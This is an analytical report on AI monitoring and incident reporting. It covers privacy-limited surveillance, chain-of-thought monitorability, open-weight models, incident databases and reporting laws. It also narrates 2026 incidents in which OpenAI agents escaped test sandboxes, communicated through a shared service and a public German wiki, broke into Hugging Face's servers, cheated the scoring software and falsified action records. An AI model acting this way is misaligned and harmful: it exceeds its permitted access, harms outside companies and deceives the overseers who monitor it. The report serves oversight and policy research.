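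A strong privacy guarantee can limit what a company can detect. In 2025, researchers at Google proposed a version of Clio that uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal almost nothing about any individual. In the simplest form of differential privacy, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. Analysts choose ε, and a lower value gives more privacy.

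This factor also limits the likelihood ratio, because the noise that hides one patient's questions also hides one attacker's. If ε is 1, one dangerous conversation can make an alarm at most 2.7 times as likely, and k such conversations at most e^k times as likely. If a danger has a base rate of one in a million, the likelihood ratio must be about a million for half the alarms to be true, so the results would have to reflect at least 14 dangerous conversations.

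Companies can avoid part of this conflict by using two separate systems. One produces aggregated, private results, which can reveal new and widespread uses. The other checks individual sessions for a few very severe harms, under strict rules about who may read those sessions. This second system needs a list of harms to check for, so the privacy rules would make surveillance less open-ended where a single conversation matters most.

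### Signs that monitoring is getting harder

Many monitors rely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to this reasoning outperformed those that saw only the model's actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. It found leading models generally but not perfectly monitorable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which had contributors from several leading AI companies, recommended investing in the method but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. It also recommended that developers consider how their decisions in building a model affect how useful its reasoning is to a monitor.

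AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. On the same day, AISI released *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which reports measurements from tests of new models before release. Many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

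A monitor's sensitivity can therefore fall even if nobody changes the monitor, much as Google's flu estimates became wrong when people began to search differently. In both cases the number of alarms might look normal. Companies would need to repeat their tests with planted behaviours on every new model.

Henry argues for relying more on a model's internal activity, because a model that behaves differently when watched would not obviously evade a tool that reads its computations. OpenAI's August system uses internal activity for its first check. But Henry also cites Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which judged that most existing techniques work poorly on large models doing long, complex tasks. Internal activity is a useful second source of evidence, but current methods are not good enough to make it the only one.

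### Models that nobody can watch centrally

The developer of an open-weight model can watch it during training and audit it before release, but cannot monitor downloaded copies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that many modified versions of such models are made specifically for harmful tasks or have their safeguards disabled. Altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

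Some central monitoring of open-weight models is still possible, because many people use them through hosting companies, which could monitor their customers. But these companies' records would cover only part of the use, and probably not the most worrying part, since someone planning serious harm has more reason than most to run a model privately.

This problem affects audits much less. Anyone can download the weights and search the model for surprising behaviour, with nearly the same access that let three of Anthropic's four teams succeed. But auditors would also have to consider what the model could do after someone modified it, and there are far more possible modifications than anyone could test.

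Monitoring closed models can also give some warning about open ones. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current gap holds, an open-weight model with the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, could appear between January and April 2027.

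If a company discovered a dangerous use of its closed model two months after release, defenders would therefore have two to five months to prepare before anyone could do the same thing unobserved with an open-weight model. They can use that time only if the company tells them about the danger. Once people use an open-weight model privately, the first outside evidence of a new danger may be a victim's report.

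## AI incident databases and reporting laws

Victims' reports reach the public mostly through the press, and two public databases collect them. Outside reports matter even when a company monitors its systems closely. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services that run generative AI, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

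### Who reports, and what a rise in reports can mean

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and a leaderboard encourages people to submit more. The database groups reports of the same event into one incident, and by October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents with 5,300 reports. It accepts any event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm, and does not require proof.

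The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the other database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which searches reputable news sources instead of relying on volunteers. The OECD also defines an incident more narrowly, requiring that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system actually led to harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment.

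Both databases rely heavily on news coverage, so they miss many minor events and over-represent famous ones. They may also omit dangerous capabilities that have hurt nobody.

The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and what share of the harm is reported. If use triples in a year, press attention raises the reported share by half, and harm per use falls by half, the count still more than doubles (3 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 2.25), even though each use has become safer.

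Readers easily mistake such counts for measurements of risk. In early 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as a default business model. Four days later, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found this fraud on an industrial scale.

### A public-health approach to incident data

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, recount that episode and try to do better. They borrow an idea from the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments had to act on poor data and often worked with broad phases instead of exact case numbers. The study assigns each type of AI incident to one of six phases:

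1. **No evidenced occurrence.** Nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody has detected one.
2. **Rare occurrence.** Incidents appear sporadically and show no sustained growth.
3. **Rapid expansion and unmitigated.** Incidents grow faster than use of the technology, and effective controls are not yet in place.
4. **Endemic and unmitigated.** Incidents settle at a persistently high rate.
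5. **Endemic and mitigated.** Incidents continue, but controls have visibly reduced their rate and severity.
6. **Rare and mitigated.** Incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work.

Each phase suggests a different response. A regulator might only keep watch during the first two, but investigate immediately during the third or fourth.

Before assigning a phase, the researchers try to correct the counts for three distortions, the first of which is reporting delay. They analysed 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, which took an average of 170 days to reach the database. The delay curve they fitted has a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of the average. Under that curve, about 59 percent of incidents are recorded within 30 days, so if three incidents from a month ago have appeared so far, the best estimate of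 the true number is about five.

Next, they divide the corrected count by exposure, meaning how much people use the technology. For autonomous vehicles, they used miles driven in California. The last correction uses Google search volumes to estimate how much of a rise in the count reflects public attention. The researchers applied it to deepfakes but not to vehicles, because they judged that bursts of coverage after a fatal crash were too brief to bias the data.

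Simple rules then assign each month to a phase. A month without incidents goes into the first phase. If the recent trend is rising by more than a set amount, the month counts as rapid expansion. Otherwise, the phase depends on whether the level is high, medium or low compared with the average for the whole series.

These rules have two weaknesses. First, every month that qualifies as "rare occurrence", with a low level and a rising trend, also qualifies as "rapid expansion". No month in the vehicle data was classified as "rare occurrence", the phase meant to give early warning. Abraham and colleagues attribute the empty phases to sparse data, but the overlap between the rules may also be responsible. Second, each series is compared only with itself, so a harm that had been equally bad from the start would look average.

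### The test against mandatory collision reports

Autonomous vehicles are a rare case where press-based incident data can be checked against more complete records. Companies that test them on public roads in California must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their mileage every year. The DMV data covered up to 22 collisions a month, while the AI Incident Database never recorded more than four incidents in a month.

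The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also used software to look for lasting changes in level. It found five in the DMV data and three in the database, and only two coincided.

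They then assigned phases to each series separately and compared the results over 85 months. (The dates they give for this period, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74 months, so one of the figures must be wrong.) The phases matched in 15.3 percent of months. Some matches would happen by luck, so the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

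A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Given how often each phase occurred in each series, chance alone would produce 9.7 percent agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062.

The comparison was somewhat biased against the database. The database recorded no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in the first phase. The DMV data had at least one collision every month, so none of its months fell in that phase. The two series therefore had to disagree on at least 46 months, which limited kappa to about 0.40 at most. The database also covers incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, so the two series partly count different things.

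Even so, 0.062 is far below 0.40. The phases matched in 13 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. A regulator with only the database would have learned almost nothing about the phase that the mandatory reports indicated. The finding is more credible because one of the researchers, Sean McGregor, developed the database and had no obvious interest in showing its limits.

The mileage data offer weak evidence that incident counts should be interpreted alongside miles driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents in the database was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the number of incidents is explained by more driving rather than more dangerous driving. But a decline of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.274), so the data are also compatible with no change in the rate.

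### The case for expert panels

The researchers then read the incident reports themselves, because the statistics were inadequate. They excluded Teslas, concentrated on California and looked for events that would have changed the number of autonomous vehicles on the road. They found three: the first incident involving Google's Waymo cars in February 2016, a collision in June 2022 that showed a competitor, Cruise, had arrived, and an accident in October 2023 after which Cruise withdrew. The last two dates are close to changes in the DMV data in December 2021 and August 2023.

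This is why they argue for panels of experts, who would use incident reports, statistics and their own knowledge of an industry to declare which phase a harm has reached. Abraham and colleagues describe the six phases as a way to structure expert judgment, not to replace it. The English epidemiologists who assessed surveillance alarms worked in a similar way, and software reproduced only about half of their decisions to issue an alert.

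The evidence for panels is much weaker than the evidence against the automatic method, because no panel took part. The researchers made a single reading themselves, with a decade of hindsight, in a paper that also analyses the DMV data. They deliberately did not use company safety reports, but they already knew what had happened to Cruise. They also assumed that no company would let its cars become more dangerous, so that the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven. This assumption rules out the kind of change that safety monitoring most needs to detect, such as a software update that makes cars worse at avoiding pedestrians. The researchers acknowledge that their reading identified changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

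A proper test would use several panels that have not seen the DMV data. Each would receive the reports available up to a given date, declare a phase, then move on to the next date. Kappa could measure how well the panels agree with one another and with the mandatory reports. The dates would have to include quiet periods, because otherwise nobody could count false alarms. Another group of experts should make the same judgments without the database, because the panels might be relying entirely on their general knowledge of the industry.

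Abraham and colleagues suggest checking phases against companies' internal incident records, insurance settlements and audits. They also propose studying driver-assistance systems, where incidents are more common. More incidents would help because a panel judging a series with at most four a month can be right or wrong largely by luck.

### Deepfakes

There are no mandatory reports of deepfakes to check against. The study analysed 296 incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. It estimated exposure by counting how many users had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools on GitHub, giving older bookmarks less weight.

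The raw counts of deepfake incidents stayed near zero through 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. After the corrections, the software dated the main change to March 2022. Over the next 43 months, the adjusted level averaged 0.43 standard deviations above normal. The researchers conclude that deepfake harm went from dormant to endemic without an outbreak in between.

This result held under different analysis settings, so it does not depend on one arbitrary choice. But every version used the same incidents from press reports and measured exposure by bookmarks, so all of them are wrong if bookmarks are a poor guide to how many people make deepfakes. The analysis also found the early date in hindsight, using later years of data that an analyst in March 2022 would not have had.

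Choosing the phase also required judgment. Under the six-phase rules, the later period counted as endemic and mitigated, but the researchers called it unmitigated because they thought no outside intervention had lowered the risk in a lasting way. Their analysis found a large fall after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but this is hard to interpret because there were very few incidents at the time.

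Abraham and colleagues compare autonomous vehicles with deepfakes and conclude that correct detection achieves less when nobody can withdraw the technology. Uber immediately suspended its autonomous vehicles after a fatal crash in 2018, because one company controlled the fleet and regulators knew whom to call. Nobody can recall a deepfake tool after thousands of people have copied it. The same is true of open-weight models with dangerous capabilities.

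### Which conditions for detecting outbreaks hold for AI

Outbreak methods work best under five conditions, which AI companies and outsiders meet to different degrees.

| Condition | Company's records of models it runs | Public incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stable baseline | Seldom | No |
| Known denominator | Yes | In a few fields |
| Confirmatory test | Often | Seldom |
| Independent cases | No | No |
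| No abrupt change with each release | No | No |

Epidemiologists often have a stable baseline for influenza because they can predict next February's levels from previous winters. The number of autonomous vehicles in use grew roughly a hundredfold over the decade that Abraham and colleagues studied, so incidents from the early years are a poor guide to what is normal now. A company's usage records may be stable for a few weeks, but new products and users soon change them.

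Calculating an incident rate requires a denominator. Health departments know roughly how many people live in a city, and a company knows how many sessions its models handled. Outsiders usually can't calculate a rate for a company's models, and nobody can for downloaded models. Even California's mileage data cover only four of the more than ten years in the vehicle study.

A laboratory test can confirm whether a patient has measles. A company can often check a suspicious AI session in a similar way, by examining its records and trying to reproduce it. A tripwire test can then show whether the model has the capability. Outsiders rarely have the records, and the AI Incident Database accepts allegations, so its entries may be unconfirmed.

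Most outbreak algorithms assume that background cases occur independently, so they treat an unusual cluster as a possible outbreak. AI incidents can violate this assumption because millions of people can use the same model, and a single fault or new trick can produce thousands of incidents at once. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether those incidents would count as one or many.

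Press coverage adds another kind of dependence, because the 75 vehicle incidents generated 565 reports. In the data that Abraham and colleagues modelled, the variance was 12 to 14 times the mean. For independent events at a steady rate, the two would be about equal. Some of the extra variation reflects real changes over time. But if the variance of a monitor's background count were 12 times as high as for independent cases, detecting a constant excess by counting would take 12 times as long. Detecting the earlier example's 10 extra sessions a day on a baseline of 100 would then take 108 days instead of nine.

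Influenza viruses mutate, but a city's entire population does not change overnight, whereas a new AI model with different abilities and faults can replace the old one for millions of users in a day. The company at least knows the date of the change, as England's health service did when a new telephone line replaced the old one. The company can also give the new model to a random half of its users and compare the two groups over the same days, which epidemiologists cannot do. This would separate the effects of the model from those of a school term or a news story.

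The methods therefore transfer best to common harms that somebody must report and that analysts can express as a rate, such as collisions per mile. They transfer poorly to a new and dangerous capability because it may appear in only a few incidents, which are more useful to read individually than to count.

### What the law requires

Reporting laws could fix some weaknesses of press-based data by requiring developers to disclose incidents, as California does for autonomous vehicles. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed such laws for the most advanced AI models. The table covers all but the Illinois law.

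| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act, frontier models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | California's definition | "Serious incidents" |
| By when | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority if lives are at imminent risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
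| Near misses | Only some deception by a model | As in California | Unclear |
| Internal use and testing | Covered, with an exception for deception that a test is designed to provoke | As in California | Unclear for models not on the EU market |

SB 53 took effect in 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53 (2025), developers must report four kinds of incident:

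- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Only the deception category covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. It excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, which is sensible because developers would otherwise have to report their own successful experiments.

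Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The public can report incidents too. Individual reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the state will publish only anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027.

New York originally planned to define a critical safety incident as one involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final amended law uses California's definition instead. The Illinois law's definition is similar. When the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the New York and California bills, the reporting deadlines were already 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. New York's reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, according to KPMG's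 comparison of state laws.

One of the EU's two sets of rules, Article 73 of the AI Act, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. Providers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten days and other serious incidents within 15 days. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports as an early-warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

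Article 55, which covers the most advanced general-purpose models, matters more for dangerous capabilities. It requires developers to report "serious incidents" but relies on a definition written for AI systems with a specific purpose. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) that "property" seems to mean physical objects. Developers might therefore not have to report that a model broke into a company's computers if it damaged nothing physical.

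The European Commission's guidelines try to close this gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as reportable, including cases where the model copies itself out of a secure environment. A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed does much the same, but neither document binds courts. Herbosch argues that both should cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, since reporting is meant to tell regulators about dangers they cannot see.

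The Act applies mainly to models on the EU market, so it is less clear whether it covers models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an internal model, but Herbosch thinks the clearest legal basis for that report was that a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part. An incident involving only internal models might go unreported. It is also unclear whether companies must report near misses.

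This uncertainty has already affected what regulators receive. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirms that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that the office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

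All these deadlines leave out part of the detection lag. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that takes six months to notice a problem can report it six and a half months after it happened and still comply. A developer could also reduce its reporting duties by monitoring less.

### Proposals to widen the laws

A reporting law works like a set of fixed capability thresholds, except that it is triggered by events instead of capabilities. Its main weakness is also incomplete coverage. For example, SB 53 does not necessarily require a report when a foreign government steals a model's weights, or when an agent escapes its test environment and attacks another company.

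California issued *Executive Order N-9-26* in September 2026, after what it called revelations of AI agents defeating companies' security protocols. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, the order asks state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control. On 18 November, the Governor announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

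LawAI proposes making several observable events reportable whether or not they cause harm: theft of unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and damage to critical infrastructure. Under the current deception category, by contrast, a developer must judge whether an incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which LawAI thinks no developer can do with confidence.

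LawAI also proposes requiring developers to report near misses and anything else they consider important for public safety, which would add an open-ended element to a fixed list. This would work only if companies report candidly, but an omission would at least be harder to excuse if internal messages showed that staff had been worried. Another proposal is a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which would reduce the incentive not to look for them.

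Other proposals concern what developers must report and what the state can do with the reports. LawAI wants the reporting duty to cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, because more efficient training will produce dangerous models below the computing threshold. The proposals would also let the state add new categories of incident by regulation, investigate with the help of outside experts, and confidentially warn other developers about a shared weakness. California may share reports with its own agencies and the federal government, but the law gives it no clear way to warn another developer.

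*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) goes further in its advice to New York. It argues that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for agents, and that the law should also consider how independently a system acts, what tools it has and where people use it. Developers of open-weight models often cannot see incidents, so the paper recommends extending reporting to the other companies in the supply chain. A firm that hosts an open model or builds a product on it may be the only one with useful records.

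Herbosch suggests that the EU's AI Office clarify its guidelines to cover near misses that reveal a materially higher risk, and extend reporting to internal models whose actions have substantial effects in Europe. He also considers protecting companies from sanctions for what they report, as aviation regulators do. Abraham and colleagues favour liability protection for companies that disclose near misses. They would set deadlines by severity, from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest.

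Wider reporting duties would bring in more trivial reports, and Sidhu and colleagues warn of the burden on the authorities that review them. England's health service could handle about 100 alarms a day only because analysts dismissed almost all of them quickly, and a small state office would need a similar way to sort its reports. But more false alarms are acceptable under a reporting law than under a rule that stops development. Protection from sanctions is harder to judge, because it should bring in more reports but, if too generous, could let a careless company escape the consequences of an accident by disclosing it.

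A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would override state rules on incident reporting, including those in California, New York and Illinois. This could widen or narrow reporting, depending on the federal definition of an incident. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement California's SB 53, argues that the state's experience could inform federal policy.

SB 53 also does not require incident reports to include how much people were using the model, the kind of figure that made California's collision reports so useful. A report must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. LawAI's amendments would not add usage to this list. If the state received 20 reports one year and 40 the next, it could not tell whether the models had become more dangerous or only more widely used.

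## How two AI incidents of 2026 came to light

In at least two incidents in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing got around their restrictions and used other people's systems without permission. In May and June, agents turned a nearly abandoned German website into a message board. In July, agents taking a hacking test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Dated traces from both incidents make it possible to work out who noticed each sign of trouble and how long it took anyone to respond.

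### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The hacking test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes without internet access and intended each agent to work alone. But the sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages. During earlier training runs, agents had begun using that service to message one another and reach the internet, and agents taking the test did the same.

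According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and copied four private code repositories. Most of this activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The table lists the signals in order, with the number of days from each one to 11 July, when the agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face, and to 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in.

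| Date in 2026 | Signal | What OpenAI did | Days to intrusion | Days to attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | No response mentioned | 46 | 55 |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity in the research network | Investigates, lets the test continue | 14 | 23 |
| 5 July | An outage alert leads responders to an administrator-level break-in | Rebuilds the service, resumes testing on 7 July | 6 | 15 |
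| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing, as it does not know | 0 | 9 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | Asks the next day whether its own data is affected | – | 4 |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual account activity | Starts stopping the tests within six hours | – | 1 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible | Informs Hugging Face | – | 0 |

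OpenAI took eight days from the start of the intrusion to notice something was wrong, and nine to connect it with Hugging Face. The lag was 55 days counting from the internal team's observation in May.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in publicly three days before OpenAI's own alert on 19 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer. The alert came from activity by the agents inside OpenAI's network that played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. If the agents had not been active in OpenAI's network after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

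### Noticing a signal and acting on it

Until 8 July, OpenAI noticed the problem fairly quickly but did too little about it. The internal team made its observation two weeks after the first message, at about the time agents first gained unauthorised internet access. The 27 June alert came within about a day of agents giving themselves administrator access to the shared service, although OpenAI did not discover that access until 5 July.

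The responders on 27 June worked out that agents taking ExploitGym were using the service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop. The alert may have looked less serious because suspicious network activity is expected when a model's assigned task is to attack software. The software had found the anomaly, but people had to decide what it meant, a problem Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap.

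On 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and reported it to the software's maker. These steps addressed the security problem but did not change what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when agents could use the message board and the internet, and had sometimes rewarded it for getting around obstacles by unintended means. Testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon.

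OpenAI reports that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance. Yet an internal team had seen an agent using it in May, and the responders had identified it in June. The Solomon Islands' disease surveillance system had a similar weakness, because it was often unclear who had to act on a signal.

Representative Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote in a letter to OpenAI that the company let evaluations continue after each of the three early signals. That is slightly unfair, because the July response interrupted testing for about two days, but testing resumed before anyone had dealt with the agents' behaviour.

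Whether to stop the test on 27 June depended on how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. If a break-in at another company would do 50 times as much harm as a pause of a few days, OpenAI should have paused once the probability of a break-in exceeded about 2 percent. Agents that were supposed to be isolated were already communicating and moving through the network, so an estimate above 2 percent would have been easy to justify. But a responder who thought the worst outcome was a spoiled test would have required a much higher probability before pausing.

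From 8 to 19 July, by contrast, OpenAI did not detect the activity. Hundreds of agents planned and carried out the attack, and nobody connected any alert with it.

The agents also acted faster than the responders on the final day. The security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself, and took control of one of the machines beneath their sandboxes. OpenAI was fortunate that the alert came before the agents read those credentials, because tampering with the tool could have made its alerts unreliable.

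### Why the monitoring did not cover these tests

OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning in many of its large training runs and in most of its employees' use of coding agents. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that this monitoring did not cover these tests. The company had prioritized monitoring coding agents over research work, and it relied on the sandboxes to contain anything that went wrong in a test.

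The tests also ran without the safeguards that protect OpenAI's products. There was a good reason to remove some of them, because a safeguard that blocks hacking would keep a tripwire test from measuring how well the model can hack. But OpenAI could still have run a monitor on ExploitGym, since one that only reads the model's reasoning and alerts a person doesn't affect the score.

This left a gap where the danger was greatest. The agents ran on a highly capable model with reduced safeguards, had instructions to attack software and, in some cases, had far more reasoning time than OpenAI's customers can buy. Some of their 898 tasks may have been impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to find the board and join in.

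OpenAI also missed a trend that developed during training. When it later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that agents had increasingly probed their environment for ways around restrictions, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. A team tracking those rates during training might have noticed the trend before anyone ran ExploitGym. Such tracking would have been open-ended surveillance, but OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to find this behaviour only after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

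### Would the production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI claims in its technical report that its product safeguards would have identified the incident as unsafe. The claim covers several safeguards, and the evidence for them differs.

The classifiers that screen for dangerous hacking would probably have flagged the agents' high-risk answers on ExploitGym. But those flags would not be very informative, because the test consists of hacking tasks. If the classifiers flag honest attempts about as often as break-ins, a flag is almost no evidence of a break-in, and a company that acted on every flag could not run the test.

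The instructions and supporting software in OpenAI's products made agents much less likely to compromise systems outside their task, by a factor of more than 100 in some preliminary experiments. These results are evidence about prevention, not detection. A hundredfold reduction would have left seven of 700 agents if each had decided independently to join an attack, but agents recruited one another through the message board, so the real effect could have been larger or smaller. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, which makes the comparison hard for outsiders to repeat.

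The best evidence concerns auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before an agent carries them out. OpenAI ran it on a set of records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. But OpenAI gives no false alarm rate, and every record came from a known incident, so a reviewer that flagged nearly everything would have done just as well on this test.

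OpenAI separately estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This fits the timeline, since the new message board had existed for about two and a half days when the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, including their attempts to deceive the scoring software. A monitor might do worse on Astra, because OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was substantially less revealing.

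One of these safeguards would probably have raised an alarm, but it is much less certain that the alarm would have stopped the attack. OpenAI's responders had received an alert two weeks earlier, traced it to the right agents and let them continue.

### What METR and Redwood Research could check

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Over six days on OpenAI's premises, they analysed more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) supports the main points of OpenAI's account. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, which began on 11 July.

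More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of its first message and exchanged over a thousand messages. Even a crude daily count would probably have revealed this activity. Activity fell on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it cannot have ended those runs in response to it.

METR's account of the motive differs in emphasis from OpenAI's technical report, which describes agents trying to steal solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task without doing it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had got its answer. This is a serious problem for a tripwire that depends on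 the score, because the test could have credited a model with solving tasks it had cheated on, and the score would not have shown that a break-in had occurred.

The researchers also found that agents had falsified about 7 percent of the records evaluated, always on a small scale, so that an agent appeared to take one action while taking another. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors ultimately receive. Both findings could be correct if the logs accurately recorded misleading commands, but a monitor would still have to detect the deception.

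The review is a weaker check on how the incident was detected than on how the AI behaved. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. It did not cover the observation in May, the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July or the company's investigation. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not confirm the claim about production safeguards. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

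OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published text, though METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also acknowledges that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, says in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for access. METR's findings may still be correct, and some are unflattering to OpenAI, but nobody outside the company has verified the dates of its internal warnings.

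### A message board on a German wiki

Nobody needed OpenAI's permission to investigate the other incident, because the evidence was on DseWiki, a public German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In May, OpenAI's agents began using it to share answers to tasks, along with ways to get around their restrictions and avoid detection. The table's dates up to July come from Willison's *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026).

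| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first posts |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents begin posting on DseWiki | 0 |
| 2 June | The site's moderator notices and starts deleting posts | 9 |
| 16 June | A week of about 13,000 edits begins | 23 |
| 22 June | Activity stops, except for a brief return on 1–2 July | 29 |
| Late August | Two outside researchers find the activity | 90 to 100 |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish | 103 |
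| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the incident | 104 |

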